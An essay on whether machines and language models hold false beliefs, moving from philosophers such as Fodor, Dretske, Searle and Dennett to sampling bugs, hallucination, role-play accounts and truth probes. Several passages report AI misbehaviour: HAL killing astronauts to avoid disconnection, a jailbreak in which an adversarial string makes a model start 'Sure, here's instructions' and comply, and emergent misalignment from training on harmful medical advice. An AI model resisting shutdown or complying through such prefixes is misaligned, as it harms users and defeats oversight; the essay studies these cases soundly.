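This distinction separates two of the prime-number machines. The short program divides by 2 and contains no sentence about primes in general, so on Fodor's view it has at most a false belief about 9. The generalising program stores the rule that every odd number above 1 is prime and draws conclusions from it, so it also has a false general belief.

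However, both verdicts assume that the marks in the store mean "prime" and not "odd", and a sentence's role in reasoning may not be enough to settle which they mean. Fodor accepted that he needed a separate theory of what inner sentences mean and how they can be false.

### States with a job to do

The American philosopher Fred Dretske centred his account on false representation. Some things carry information without anybody's help, as smoke does about fire or tree rings do about a tree's age. But such natural signs cannot be false, because if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. Since a belief that there is a fire can be false, believing must involve more than carrying information.

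Dretske added the idea of a function, which Feser (2010) explains with a faulty doorbell. If the bell rings when nobody has touched the button, we still take the ringing to mean that someone is at the door, because the bell's function is to indicate that. But people gave the bell its function, and Dretske wanted to find states that get their functions in some other way.

He found one way in learning. As Stich summarises the account, an animal begins with an inner state that indicates some condition in the world. Because the state indicates that condition, conditioning makes it cause a certain movement. From then on, indicating the condition is the state's function, and the state is a belief or at least a "proto-belief". For example, a dog might learn to run to the door at the sound of its owner's car. If a neighbour buys the same model, the dog will run to the door for the wrong car. The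 dog's inner state is then false, although its hearing and memory are working properly.

The dog also believes something that it never says. In a creature that can speak, speech is only one of the movements that a state might control, so the creature can say one thing while a state that guides its legs or hands represents another. On Dretske's account, the answer to all three questions is therefore yes. If programmers gave a machine's state its function, the state has only a borrowed meaning, like the doorbell's, but a state that acquired its function through the machine's own learning could have a meaning of its own.

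It is often hard to say exactly what the job is. Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which also takes them downwards, away from oxygen that would kill them. If somebody holds a bar magnet above the water, the bacteria swim up and die. If the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of safe water, they indicated the wrong direction. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so correctly, and the bacteria were unlucky.

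One way to choose is to look at how the rest of the system uses the signal. The essay *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that climb trees when they hear the leopard alarm, look up at the eagle alarm and look down at the snake alarm. On this view, an alarm is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. This view favours the reading that the bacteria's magnets were wrong, because swimming upwards did not help the bacteria survive.

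In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012), Mendelovici argues that Dretske's theory, among others, also has difficulty allowing for states that are wrong in the same way every time. She suggests that colours might not exist, in which case all our experiences of colour would be mistaken in the same way. Suppose a machine has a state that comes on for every odd number and no even one. It would be natural for Dretske to say that the state represents oddness and is always right. To say instead that it represents primes and is often wrong, we would need something in its history, or in how the rest of the machine uses it, that gave it the job of picking out primes.

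### When behaviour points both ways

Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions we associate with believing it, an account that requires neither inner sentences nor functions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will typically say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and feel surprised if she finds none. No single disposition is essential. If she had a reason to keep the beer secret, her failure to mention it would not count against her believing it is there.

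Schwitzgebel therefore allows silent beliefs and insincere statements. He also allows false beliefs in a healthy believer, since a person can have all the right dispositions when somebody else has already drunk the beer. His account is distinctive in how it treats mixed cases. He describes a professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, and she takes longer to recognise that a black student is bright. Schwitzgebel denies that Juliet must either believe in equal intelligence or not. In his view, she has some of the dispositions and lacks others, and there is no further fact to discover once we have described them all.

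This resembles what Dennett says about breakdowns, but nothing in Juliet has broken. A critic who sides with Fodor may object that she could have two conflicting sentences in her head, one controlling her arguments and the other her surprise. If so, a description of her dispositions would leave out what explains them. Schwitzgebel can accept that explanation if psychologists find evidence for it, and still deny that either sentence is what she really believes.

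Machines also fit his account less well than it may seem, because some of the dispositions on his list are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise. A machine with no experiences could match only part of the list, however well it talked and acted.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. If such people are possible, a mental state does not require any particular behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argued that behaviour is not enough for intelligence either. He described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation on any subject for an hour but had no intelligence.

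Block imagined a machine for which a large team of programmers writes down every conversation that a person could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the machine a consistent character, they might write the replies that his Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on. Block thought that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of anything clever it types, such as a good pun.

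Block argues that an intelligent machine would have its own means of learning and solving problems, so the intelligence it showed by using them would belong to it, just as ours belongs to us and not to our parents. This is his answer to the objection that programmers are behind everything a computer does. He compares his own machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who discovers the trick will stop thinking of the man as a genius, although his moves were brilliant.

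Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up all its replies. He considers an estimate that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his opponents claim to say what intelligence is, so a machine that nobody could build still refutes them if it can be described without contradiction. But because no real machine could look up all its replies, a long and sensible conversation with one on unexpected subjects is good evidence that something more complex is going on inside it.

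Block's argument is about intelligence, but it applies to belief too. Suppose that in the stored conversation someone asks whether 9 is prime and later asks for the sum of the odd primes below 10. An engineer changes the first reply from "9 is not prime" to "9 is prime". The second reply is still 15, because the machine never uses its reply about 9 to work out anything else. The machine stores many sentences, but none functions as a belief, so Fodor can deny that it believes any of them. Dennett and Schwitzgebel have more difficulty denying that it has beliefs, since its outward conversation is as good as Aunt Bertha's. Dennett could at least point out that we have no such machine to explain.

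### Does behaviour distinguish every inner state?

A theorem in Malicki's (2021) *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Malicki calls two states of a Turing machine behaviourally equivalent if the machine would behave the same way after starting in either, whatever was on its tape. "Behaviour" here means everything that happens on the tape and every position of the scanner. He proved that for every Turing machine there is another that behaves in the same way and has no two equivalent states. Any two inner states of the second machine would therefore produce different behaviour on some tape.

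A blinking lamp is enough to show how the proof works:

| State | Lamp | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| P | on | Q |
| Q | off | R |
| R | on | S |
| S | off | P |

Starting from P, the lamp goes on, off, on, off. Starting from R, it does the same, so P and R are equivalent, and so are Q and S. We can change the second row so that Q leads back to P instead of on to R. The lamp blinks as before, but nothing leads to R, so we can delete it. Nothing then leads to S, so we can delete that too. The remaining lamp has two states, one lit and one dark, and anyone who watches it can tell them apart. Malicki shows that the same procedure works for any Turing machine and always comes to an end.

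The theorem is a problem for machine functionalism, the view that mental states are inner states of a Turing machine. If a machine table explains a woman's behaviour using two equivalent states that correspond to two different beliefs, another table would explain her behaviour equally well without them. Malicki concludes that if we rely only on machine functionalism, we can reduce mental states to behavioural ones.

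However, the theorem does not show that all the inner states of the original machine differ in behaviour. The four-state lamp still has four states after we design a simpler one, and an engineer could open it and count them. Malicki accepts that the original might be the right model of somebody's mind, but thinks we would need another argument to show this. Looking inside might provide that argument.

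The theorem also doesn't show that we can read a machine's beliefs from what it says. Malicki counts the whole tape as behaviour because he treats it as the machine's environment, but a computer also uses the tape as its working memory. He explains that in a theory like Fodor's, the tape would hold the content of a person's thoughts. Jones would expect to meet Cecil at the railway station if the central unit were in its expecting state and the scanner were at the words "meet Cecil at the railway station". Someone who observes all of a machine's behaviour in this sense therefore sees its memory as well as its printout. The machine with the bad printer has "not prime" on its tape and "9 is prime" on the paper, and the theorem doesn't help someone who sees only the paper.

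The states in Malicki's second machine also differ only in what the machine would do from some starting tape, which it may never be given. A belief could therefore be distinguishable by behaviour in his sense and still never be spoken.

For similar reasons, the theorem does not conflict with Block's argument. A machine that divides 9 by 3 leaves different marks on its tape from one that looks up "9 is not prime" in a list, so the two are not behaviourally equivalent in Malicki's sense, even if they always print the same answers.

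### Whose meanings are they?

The American philosopher John Searle thought all of this misses what is special about belief. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters with other characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't understand a word, and the characters have meaning only for the people outside. Since all he is doing in the room is running a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

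Searle applied this to McCarthy's thermostat too. If a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as we do, he argued, then the study of the mind has lost its subject, because it was supposed to explain what people have and thermostats lack. In his view, a computer's states have only the meanings that its users give them. The switch setting in the prime-number machine means "prime" only because people read it that way, as they do ink on a page. On this view, a machine has no beliefs, true or false, so it doesn't believe what it says or anything else.

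A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room, with its instructions and files, may understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and work outdoors, and he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply are not persuaded, because a man may contain a system that understands something he does not. The example mostly shows that the two sides have different intuitions.

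McCarthy's letter to Putnam suggests another reply. In a lecture, Putnam had mentioned symbols that could represent either prime numbers or apple trees. McCarthy (1979) doubted that any interesting example exists. He knew of no coded message, much longer than its key, that anyone had decoded in two ways. If this is right, the users of a large machine are not free to read its symbols as they please. Machine T's few sentences had two consistent readings, but McCarthy expected a single reading only for large bodies of symbols. We could also swap 1 and 0 throughout a computer's store and still describe its circuits consistently, but a letter in its files would become nonsense.

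This is a good answer to the claim that a machine's symbols mean whatever we choose, but a weaker one to Searle, because a coded letter in a drawer also has only one sensible reading, and neither the letter nor the drawer understands the message.

Dennett's reply goes further by asking what connects the symbols to the world. The simple thermostat has no concept of heat, and the same device could control the water level in a tank. But suppose we give it eyes that can recognise shivering people, some facts about geography, and the task of buying its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without rebuilding it. Eventually, Dennett writes, we reach systems whose states have only one workable interpretation in practice, though never only one in principle. The coded letter has no such connections, since nothing in the drawer responds to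 what the letter is about.

Dretske could add that a machine that learns may get some of its meanings from its own history. Dennett thought human beings have no more than this either. If a vending machine's states mean something only because of what its designers and owners use it for, then our own states mean something only because of what natural selection used them for. Searle found this absurd because he thought it obvious that his thoughts mean something without anyone interpreting them. His objection is hard to resist for a simple machine such as a thermostat, but it becomes less convincing as a machine uses its own states to do more for itself.

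Even someone who agrees with Searle can distinguish what a machine stores from what it prints. Searle accepted that we often speak as if machines had beliefs, and he considered this harmless as long as we don't take it literally. In that sense, the machine with the bad printer behaves as if it believed one thing while printing another.

### Did any of the four machines believe that 9 is prime?

The four machines printed "9 is prime" because of a stuck relay, a bad printer, a program that tests only division by 2, and a generalisation from 3, 5 and 7. Applying the accounts to what each machine printed and to how it then added up the odd primes gives roughly these verdicts:

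| | Stuck relay | Bad printer | Divides by 2 only | Generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Dennett | unclear | no | unclear | yes |
| Fodor | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Dretske | no, its meaning is borrowed | no | no, its meaning is borrowed | perhaps |
| Schwitzgebel | partly | mostly not | partly | partly |
| Searle | no | no | no | no |

McCarthy, Dennett and Fodor can all say that the machine with the bad printer believed the opposite of what it printed, because it left 9 out when it added up the odd primes. They would lose this reason if the machine used the stored verdict only for printing. Schwitzgebel's answer is less definite because the machine has so few dispositions of any kind, but he doesn't have to say that it believed its printout. He could treat the bad printer as an excuse, as we would with a man who cannot speak clearly.

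The stuck relay is a difficult case for Dennett. We need the physical stance to explain how the wrong verdict got into the store. After that, the intentional stance works again, since anyone who supposes that the machine takes 9 to be prime will correctly predict a total of 24. For Fodor, it doesn't matter how the verdict got there, provided that the machine then uses it as a premise. This seems right for people too. If a blow to the head left a man convinced that 9 is prime, we would attribute his belief to the injury, but we would not deny that he had it.

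Dretske's "perhaps" is the least settled verdict in the table. The generalising program is the only one of the four that acquired its rule from examples, so its inner state is the best candidate for having a meaning of its own. But the examples 3, 5 and 7 are all odd as well as prime, so they could not have given the state the job of indicating primes rather than odd numbers. If the state means "odd", what the program registered about 9 was true, and only the English word on the printout was false. If the program's use of the state to add up primes fixes the meaning, the state means "prime" and the program was wrong about 9. On Dretske's account, the operator's intention that the program learn about primes can give the state only a borrowed meaning, like the doorbell's.

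## When a machine that has learned is wrong, whose mistake is it?

The generalising program found its rule about odd numbers by itself, but people wrote the program and chose 3, 5 and 7 as its examples. A sceptic could therefore say that the false sentence about 9 is their mistake, not the machine's. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and then, usually, to answer as an assistant. The sceptic's objection is harder to assess for such a model, because it learns from more text than anyone could read and nobody writes its answers in advance.

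### The phonograph argument

In his 1964 paper on robots, Putnam considered a version of this objection about jokes. According to the phonograph argument, a robot plays behaviour only as a record player plays music, so anyone who laughs at a robot's joke is really appreciating the programmer's wit. Putnam replied that this ignores robots that learn. He agreed that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were only a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail, as in Block's conversation machine. But a robot might start out as helpless as a newborn and pick up our culture by growing up among people. If it then made up a joke, the programmer would not have invented the joke, only "a system which could one day produce new jokes".

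If a violinist plays a wrong note in the studio, every copy of the record repeats it, and the mistake is the violinist's. The prime-testing program that divides only by 2 is a little like that record, because its programmer could find the omission by reading the code. But whoever wrote the generalising program could read every line without finding anything about odd numbers.

Putnam's reply shows that the joke isn't the programmer's, but we need another reason to call it the robot's. The maker of a roulette wheel can't foresee where the ball will land either, but nobody credits the wheel with the result.

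Putnam also considered the reprogramming argument, that a robot has no character of its own because somebody could make it behave in the opposite way at any time. Its proponents say that a human being altered so completely would be a monster. Putnam asked us to imagine a brain operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen. If the man can still learn, develop and change, perhaps even back into a criminal, the surgeon has not created a monster. A robot with the same psychology as a human being could be altered only as much as a human being could. Similarly, engineers can change what a language model says by retraining it, but a teacher can also change a pupil's mind, and the pupil's earlier belief was still her own.

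Both arguments assume that robots are artefacts whose designers settled their behaviour in advance. Putnam pointed out that this is not true of every imaginable robot and might turn out to be true of us. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and foreseen everything we say, these arguments would imply that we aren't conscious, and by the same reasoning none of our mistakes would be our own.

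### What HAL believed

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 1996) approached the question of HAL's guilt through a real machine, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which had just won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue calculated that it had time to capture a stray pawn. Dennett thought that its chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, would never have dared to consider that move. He argued that Hsu deserved congratulations, as Kasparov's teachers did for Kasparov's victories, but that Deep Blue had found the winning moves. By the same reasoning, a losing move that Hsu hadn't foreseen would have been Deep Blue's mistake.

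Dennett thought that moral guilt requires more than Deep Blue had, including beliefs about one's own beliefs. HAL seems to have these, but we still need to know how it got the beliefs it acted on. One of the astronauts says that HAL seems emotional because it is "programmed that way". Dennett explains that this could mean that the programmers stored sentences such as "I'm afraid" for use at suitable moments, or that they gave HAL inner states that redirect its attention and change its priorities, as fear does in people. "Somebody programmed it to say that 9 is prime" is ambiguous in the same way. The machine might store the sentence "9 is prime", or it might contain a verdict that 9 is prime, which it also uses when adding up primes.

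Arthur C. Clarke's novel describes HAL as trained for its mission. Dennett distinguishes training from brainwashing by asking whether the agent can still think for itself, meaning that reasons and new evidence can change its mind. The generalising program passes a very modest version of this test, since a counterexample makes it look for another rule, but the short program and the roulette wheel fail it.

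A machine can also be wrong even when nobody has done a bad job. HAL is supposedly incapable of error, which Dennett thought came close to contradicting its description as a "heuristically programmed" computer. Heuristic programs save time by cutting their searches short, so they must sometimes miss something. Dennett quotes Turing's remark from a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

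HAL may also have failed to understand that disconnection was reversible. Dennett suggests that we might then blame HAL's trainers for not briefing it properly. The false belief would still be HAL's, because we need it to explain what HAL did. Similarly, if a careless teacher tells a child that 9 is prime, the child holds the false belief, but most of the blame is the teacher's.

### How a language model picks a word

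It was clear who held HAL's beliefs, but several things in a language model could count as the program, and each can go wrong in a different way.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network uses its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training, to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

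Suppose a user asks whether 9 is prime and the answer so far is "9 is". With invented scores and a vocabulary of only four words, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 5 | 148.4 | 83% |
| prime | 3 | 20.1 | 11% |
| odd | 2 | 7.4 | 4% |
| divisible | 1 | 2.7 | 2% |

A separate procedure, the sampler, then picks one word at random according to the probabilities. The system adds that word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text to get the next word. Engineers often limit the sampler to the most likely words, keeping just enough for their combined probability to reach a chosen total. If the total is 99%, all four words stay in, and the sampler will pick "prime" about one time in nine. If it is 80%, only "not" remains. Engineers can also set a quantity called the temperature to zero, which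 makes the sampler always pick the most likely word.

A system that is working correctly can therefore print "9 is prime" by chance, even though its network gives the right answer a much higher probability. This didn't happen with any of the four prime-number machines, because none of them picked words at random.

"The program" could mean four things. One is the training code, which people wrote, but which contains nothing about primes and only adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Another is the weights themselves. Nobody wrote them, so a wrong answer that comes from them is at most a programming error without a programmer. Dennett's robot Cog would have raised the same difficulty by redesigning itself. "The program" could also mean the code that runs the weights and samples the words. Finally, it could mean the character that the model plays, such as a helpful assistant,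 which developers specify partly through further training and partly in written instructions.

A false answer can start at any of these points:

| Where it starts | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Many web pages repeat a misconception | Correct or remove the pages |
| Training procedure | The scoring rewards a guess over "I don't know" | Change the scoring |
| Weights | A model that is good at mathematics puts 9.11 above 9.9 | Train the model further |
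| Code that runs the model | The sampler loses the likeliest word | Correct the code |
| Random choice | The sampler picks "prime" at 11% | Lower the temperature |
| Character | A model playing Aristotle denies that the Earth orbits the Sun | None needed |

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes the error about 9.11 as an example, and the Aristotle example comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026). All six examples are errors of conclusion in Turing's sense, but it would be odd to blame anyone for the last.

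### When the likeliest word went missing

In August 2025, several faults in the software that runs Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, made its answers worse. One made the sampler drop the most likely word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes the faults.

Engineers had first seen the most likely word disappear in December 2024, on one type of chip. Two operations that should have picked the same word as most likely were running at different levels of precision. In a simplified case, one operation might record the highest probability as 0.8309 while another rounds it to 0.83. A rule that keeps only words at or above the recorded maximum would then throw out the top word. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to address the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug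 in which a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it failed could depend on which operations had run before it, or on whether a debugging tool was switched on, so the same question might get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

If the sampler loses "not" in our example, the probability of "prime" rises from 11% to 67%. At a temperature of zero, the answer will always be "9 is prime". This closely resembles the old machine whose printer dropped the word "not". The network had given the right word the highest probability and its weights were unchanged, so we have good reason to call the result a verbal slip.

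However, the chips carried out the instructions they received. The bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chip, so it was a programming error, unlike Putnam's verbal slips, which came from accidents in the printer. The December problem is less clear-cut, because Anthropic later recognised the change of precision as expected behaviour under one of the compiler's settings. Whether the compiler or the sampling code was wrong depends on the specification we judge them by.

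More importantly, a language model's output becomes part of its input. The false printout from Putnam's machine T had no effect on what T did next. Once a language model has written "9 is prime", the network calculates every later word from text that includes this claim, and it may continue with "because its only divisors are 1 and 9". Marks and colleagues describe attacks that exploit this. A strange string of characters makes the model begin its reply to a harmful request with words such as "Sure, here's instructions", and the model then tends to comply. If our model later adds up the odd primes below 10 and gets 24, it has used its earlier mistake as a premise.

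But Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to Anthropic, which gives this as one reason its tests missed the faults. Marks and colleagues report a similar recovery where neither the chips nor the sampler seem to have been at fault. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, wrote in its preliminary reasoning that this was correct. It then answered that it was incorrect, and in the next line apologised and said that it was true. They attribute the wrong answer to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple questions about arithmetic. In a person we would call this a slip of the tongue, although here the cause was presumably in the weights. How the model treats a false sentence afterwards is therefore better evidence of a slip than where the sentence came from.

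Another of the August faults was more like the stuck relay than the bad printer, because the probabilities themselves were wrong. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear, so some people who asked a question in English may have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. This was a miscomputation, although a reader would probably have taken the greeting for a slip.

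### Why guessing pays

Models also produce falsehoods when all of this software works. A plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence is usually called a hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

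They explain such answers in two stages. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They compare producing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. In the recognition test, half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. We can use a language model as the classifier by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods.

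Suppose the model accepts 40% of the falsehoods. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so together they have more than 40% of the model's total probability, which means that the model will produce a falsehood more than 40% of the time. But falsehoods are only half of the test, so these mistakes add only 20% to its error rate on the test. The rate at which it produces falsehoods is at least twice as high. A similar argument covers true statements that the model rejects, with two corrections:

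rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid answers. One person's birthday has two, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong answers, so V/E is only about 0.005. The other correction, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. If δ is zero and the model gets 20% of the test wrong, at least 39% of its statements will be false.

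This matters most for facts that follow no pattern, since nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues use Turing's idea that the share of a sample made up of things that occur only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays, even if every sentence it learned from was true. A system could avoid all such errors by answering from a fixed list and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would be very bad at predicting text.

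Further training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for saying "I don't know".

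They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
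|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

The paper itself gives the penalty in the third row as 2, which doesn't fit its formula.

If this account is right, the errors from pretraining are not programming errors. The model predicts about as well as its examples allow, much like the program that saw only 3, 5 and 7, and more examples would help. The scoring is easier to describe as a programming error. Developers who want honest answers but reward bluffing have written down the wrong requirement, and the training procedure implements it correctly. Fresco and Primiero would place this fault in the specification. The developers are then responsible for the model's habit of guessing, but it would be strange to say they were mistaken about Kalai's birthday, since none of them chose 3 July.

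### Did the model believe its guess?

Shanahan and colleagues suggest asking the same question many times. A model that is making something up will give answers with very different meanings, while one that has wrong information in its weights will keep giving much the same answer. By this test, DeepSeek-V3 had no belief about Kalai's birthday, and it stated each date more confidently than its probabilities justified. At a temperature of zero, however, even a wild guess will come out the same every time, so it is safer to look at the probabilities than to count the answers. Researchers can also get separate evidence by looking inside a model for signs that it lacks the answer.

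Shanahan and colleagues would not call even a stable false answer a belief in the literal sense. In their view, a language model plays characters that have beliefs and intentions but has none of its own; it is "role-play all the way down". People say false things because they are mistaken, lying or prone to making things up, and only the last of these applies literally to a model. If a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France, the 2018 winners, are the champions, it is playing a helpful, truthful person who is speaking from the standpoint of 2018. The character is honestly mistaken, and the network has produced a suitable line for it.

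They support this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game chooses an object and answers questions about it. A language model can give consistent answers without choosing an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. So there need not have been any fact about which object it had in mind. They add that the model could easily avoid this by writing the object down in a monologue hidden from the user. Many current models do write out reasoning before they answer, so the example applies less to them.

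One difficulty for the role-play view is explaining why the character is wrong. Marks and colleagues, who also treat the assistant as a character and the network as something like its author, imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have been using the number for some other purpose, such as a coded message. When a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the network doesn't know the number. The World Cup example is similar, because this network could not have written a better-informed character, so some of the ignorance is the network's own.

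Shanahan and colleagues can reply that the weights contain wrong information, as an old almanac does, and that an almanac believes nothing. This is fair, but a language model, unlike an almanac, uses its contents to answer new questions. Goldstein and Levinstein go further in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that language models meet important conditions for representing the world on several philosophical theories. The role-play paper also concentrated on models that had only been pretrained, and it allowed that further training might start to break down the distinction between the network and its characters. Marks and colleagues think that such training mostly refines one character, the assistant, but they are unsure whether the network also has aims of its own. If it did, a false answer might be a lie by the network even though the assistant character was honest.

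Other philosophers think the character may have real beliefs. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply to Jonathan Birch, who calls the character an illusion because computers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each handle a different step of the same conversation. They answer that the character exists in the conversation rather than in any one computer. They contrast it with a queen played by someone in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. We could predict the game by attributing beliefs to the queen, but the player's beliefs explain it more simply, so the queen has no mind. They argue that no such simpler explanation is available for a conversation with a language model. If so, the character's beliefs are real on Dennett's account of belief, which they adopt without trying to prove. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When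 We Talk to Language Models*, similarly attributes "quasi-beliefs" to an entity tied to a conversation thread.

On this view, the mistake about France belongs to the character in each conversation. An assistant that made the mistake in Vancouver and corrected it in Texas would have changed its mind. This view works well for errors that arise in a single conversation, such as a slip the model then builds on. It is less satisfying for an error that appears in a million conversations at once, because a million separate false beliefs would have a single cause in the weights.

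An experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues suggests that "role-play" covers quite different cases. They trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to play people from the past, such as Charles Darwin. They then inserted claims into its replies that these people would have accepted but that we now know to be false, for example that light travels through an invisible ether. In one test they responded, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and in another they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. They also tested models with "emergent misalignment", using a different set of false claims. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here giving harmful medical advice, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

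| Training | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on the character's outlook | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 56% | 82% |

The model with 300 examples talked like Darwin but usually withdrew Darwin's errors when challenged. For claims that were true both in Darwin's time and now, it held its position 65% of the time, so it was not simply giving way to pressure. This fits the idea of the model as an actor with little commitment to its lines. The other two models used false claims as premises much more often, which is a large part of what McCarthy and Fodor require of a belief.

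Shanahan and colleagues could say that these models were playing more stubborn characters. But a character that defends a claim and draws conclusions from it, no matter who asks, is hard to tell from a believer by its words alone. They conceded a related point, that a model able to send email or move money can harm people even if it is only playing a role.

The inner measurements of the misaligned models shifted most for claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people who committed them. The models' training examples had been about medicine, and no trainer had written those claims, just as the programmer did not write the joke in Putnam's reply to the phonograph argument. But the trainers still chose to teach the models harmful answers. Like the trainers who failed to brief HAL, they can be to blame for a falsehood they never believed or wrote.

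## Do language models hold information that their answers contradict?

An engineer could tell that the machine with the bad printer held the right verdict about 9, because she could find the switch that recorded it and knew from a manual which setting meant "prime". Nobody has such a manual for a language model. Researchers with a copy of the network can read and change every number in it while it runs, but the numbers came from training, and no designer decided what they would stand for. Researchers need a way to interpret those numbers before they can find out whether a model holds information that its answer contradicts.

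### How a probe works

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token in a sentence, and revises the list in a series of layers. Each layer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's list can reflect the whole sentence.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes some of these activations as its only input. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used one to estimate the probability that a statement was true, whether the model was reading the statement or had written it. To train such a probe, researchers run many true and false sentences through the model, record the activations, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe's outputs match the correct labels.

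A real probe may use thousands of activations. With only two, h₁ and h₂, a trained probe might compute the score 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 and turn it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)):

| Sentence | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 3 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Madrid is in France | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |

Researchers then test the probe on new sentences. If half of them are true, guessing will get about 50% right, so a score of 80% shows that the activations carry information that helps separate the true test sentences from the false ones. It doesn't show that the network uses this information. A microphone beside an old relay computer might pick up different clicks for long and short sums, although the sound plays no part in the calculation.

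A high score also doesn't show that the information is about truth. A probe generalises from examples, so it can go wrong in the same way as the program that was given 3, 5 and 7. If the true sentences in its training set are also the ones that people write most often, the probe may learn to detect common sentences instead.

### A probe that needs no answers

Labels are available only for questions that people can already answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a probe without labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

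Their method takes a yes–no question, such as "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the first version a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Training looks for weights that make this penalty as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

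[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

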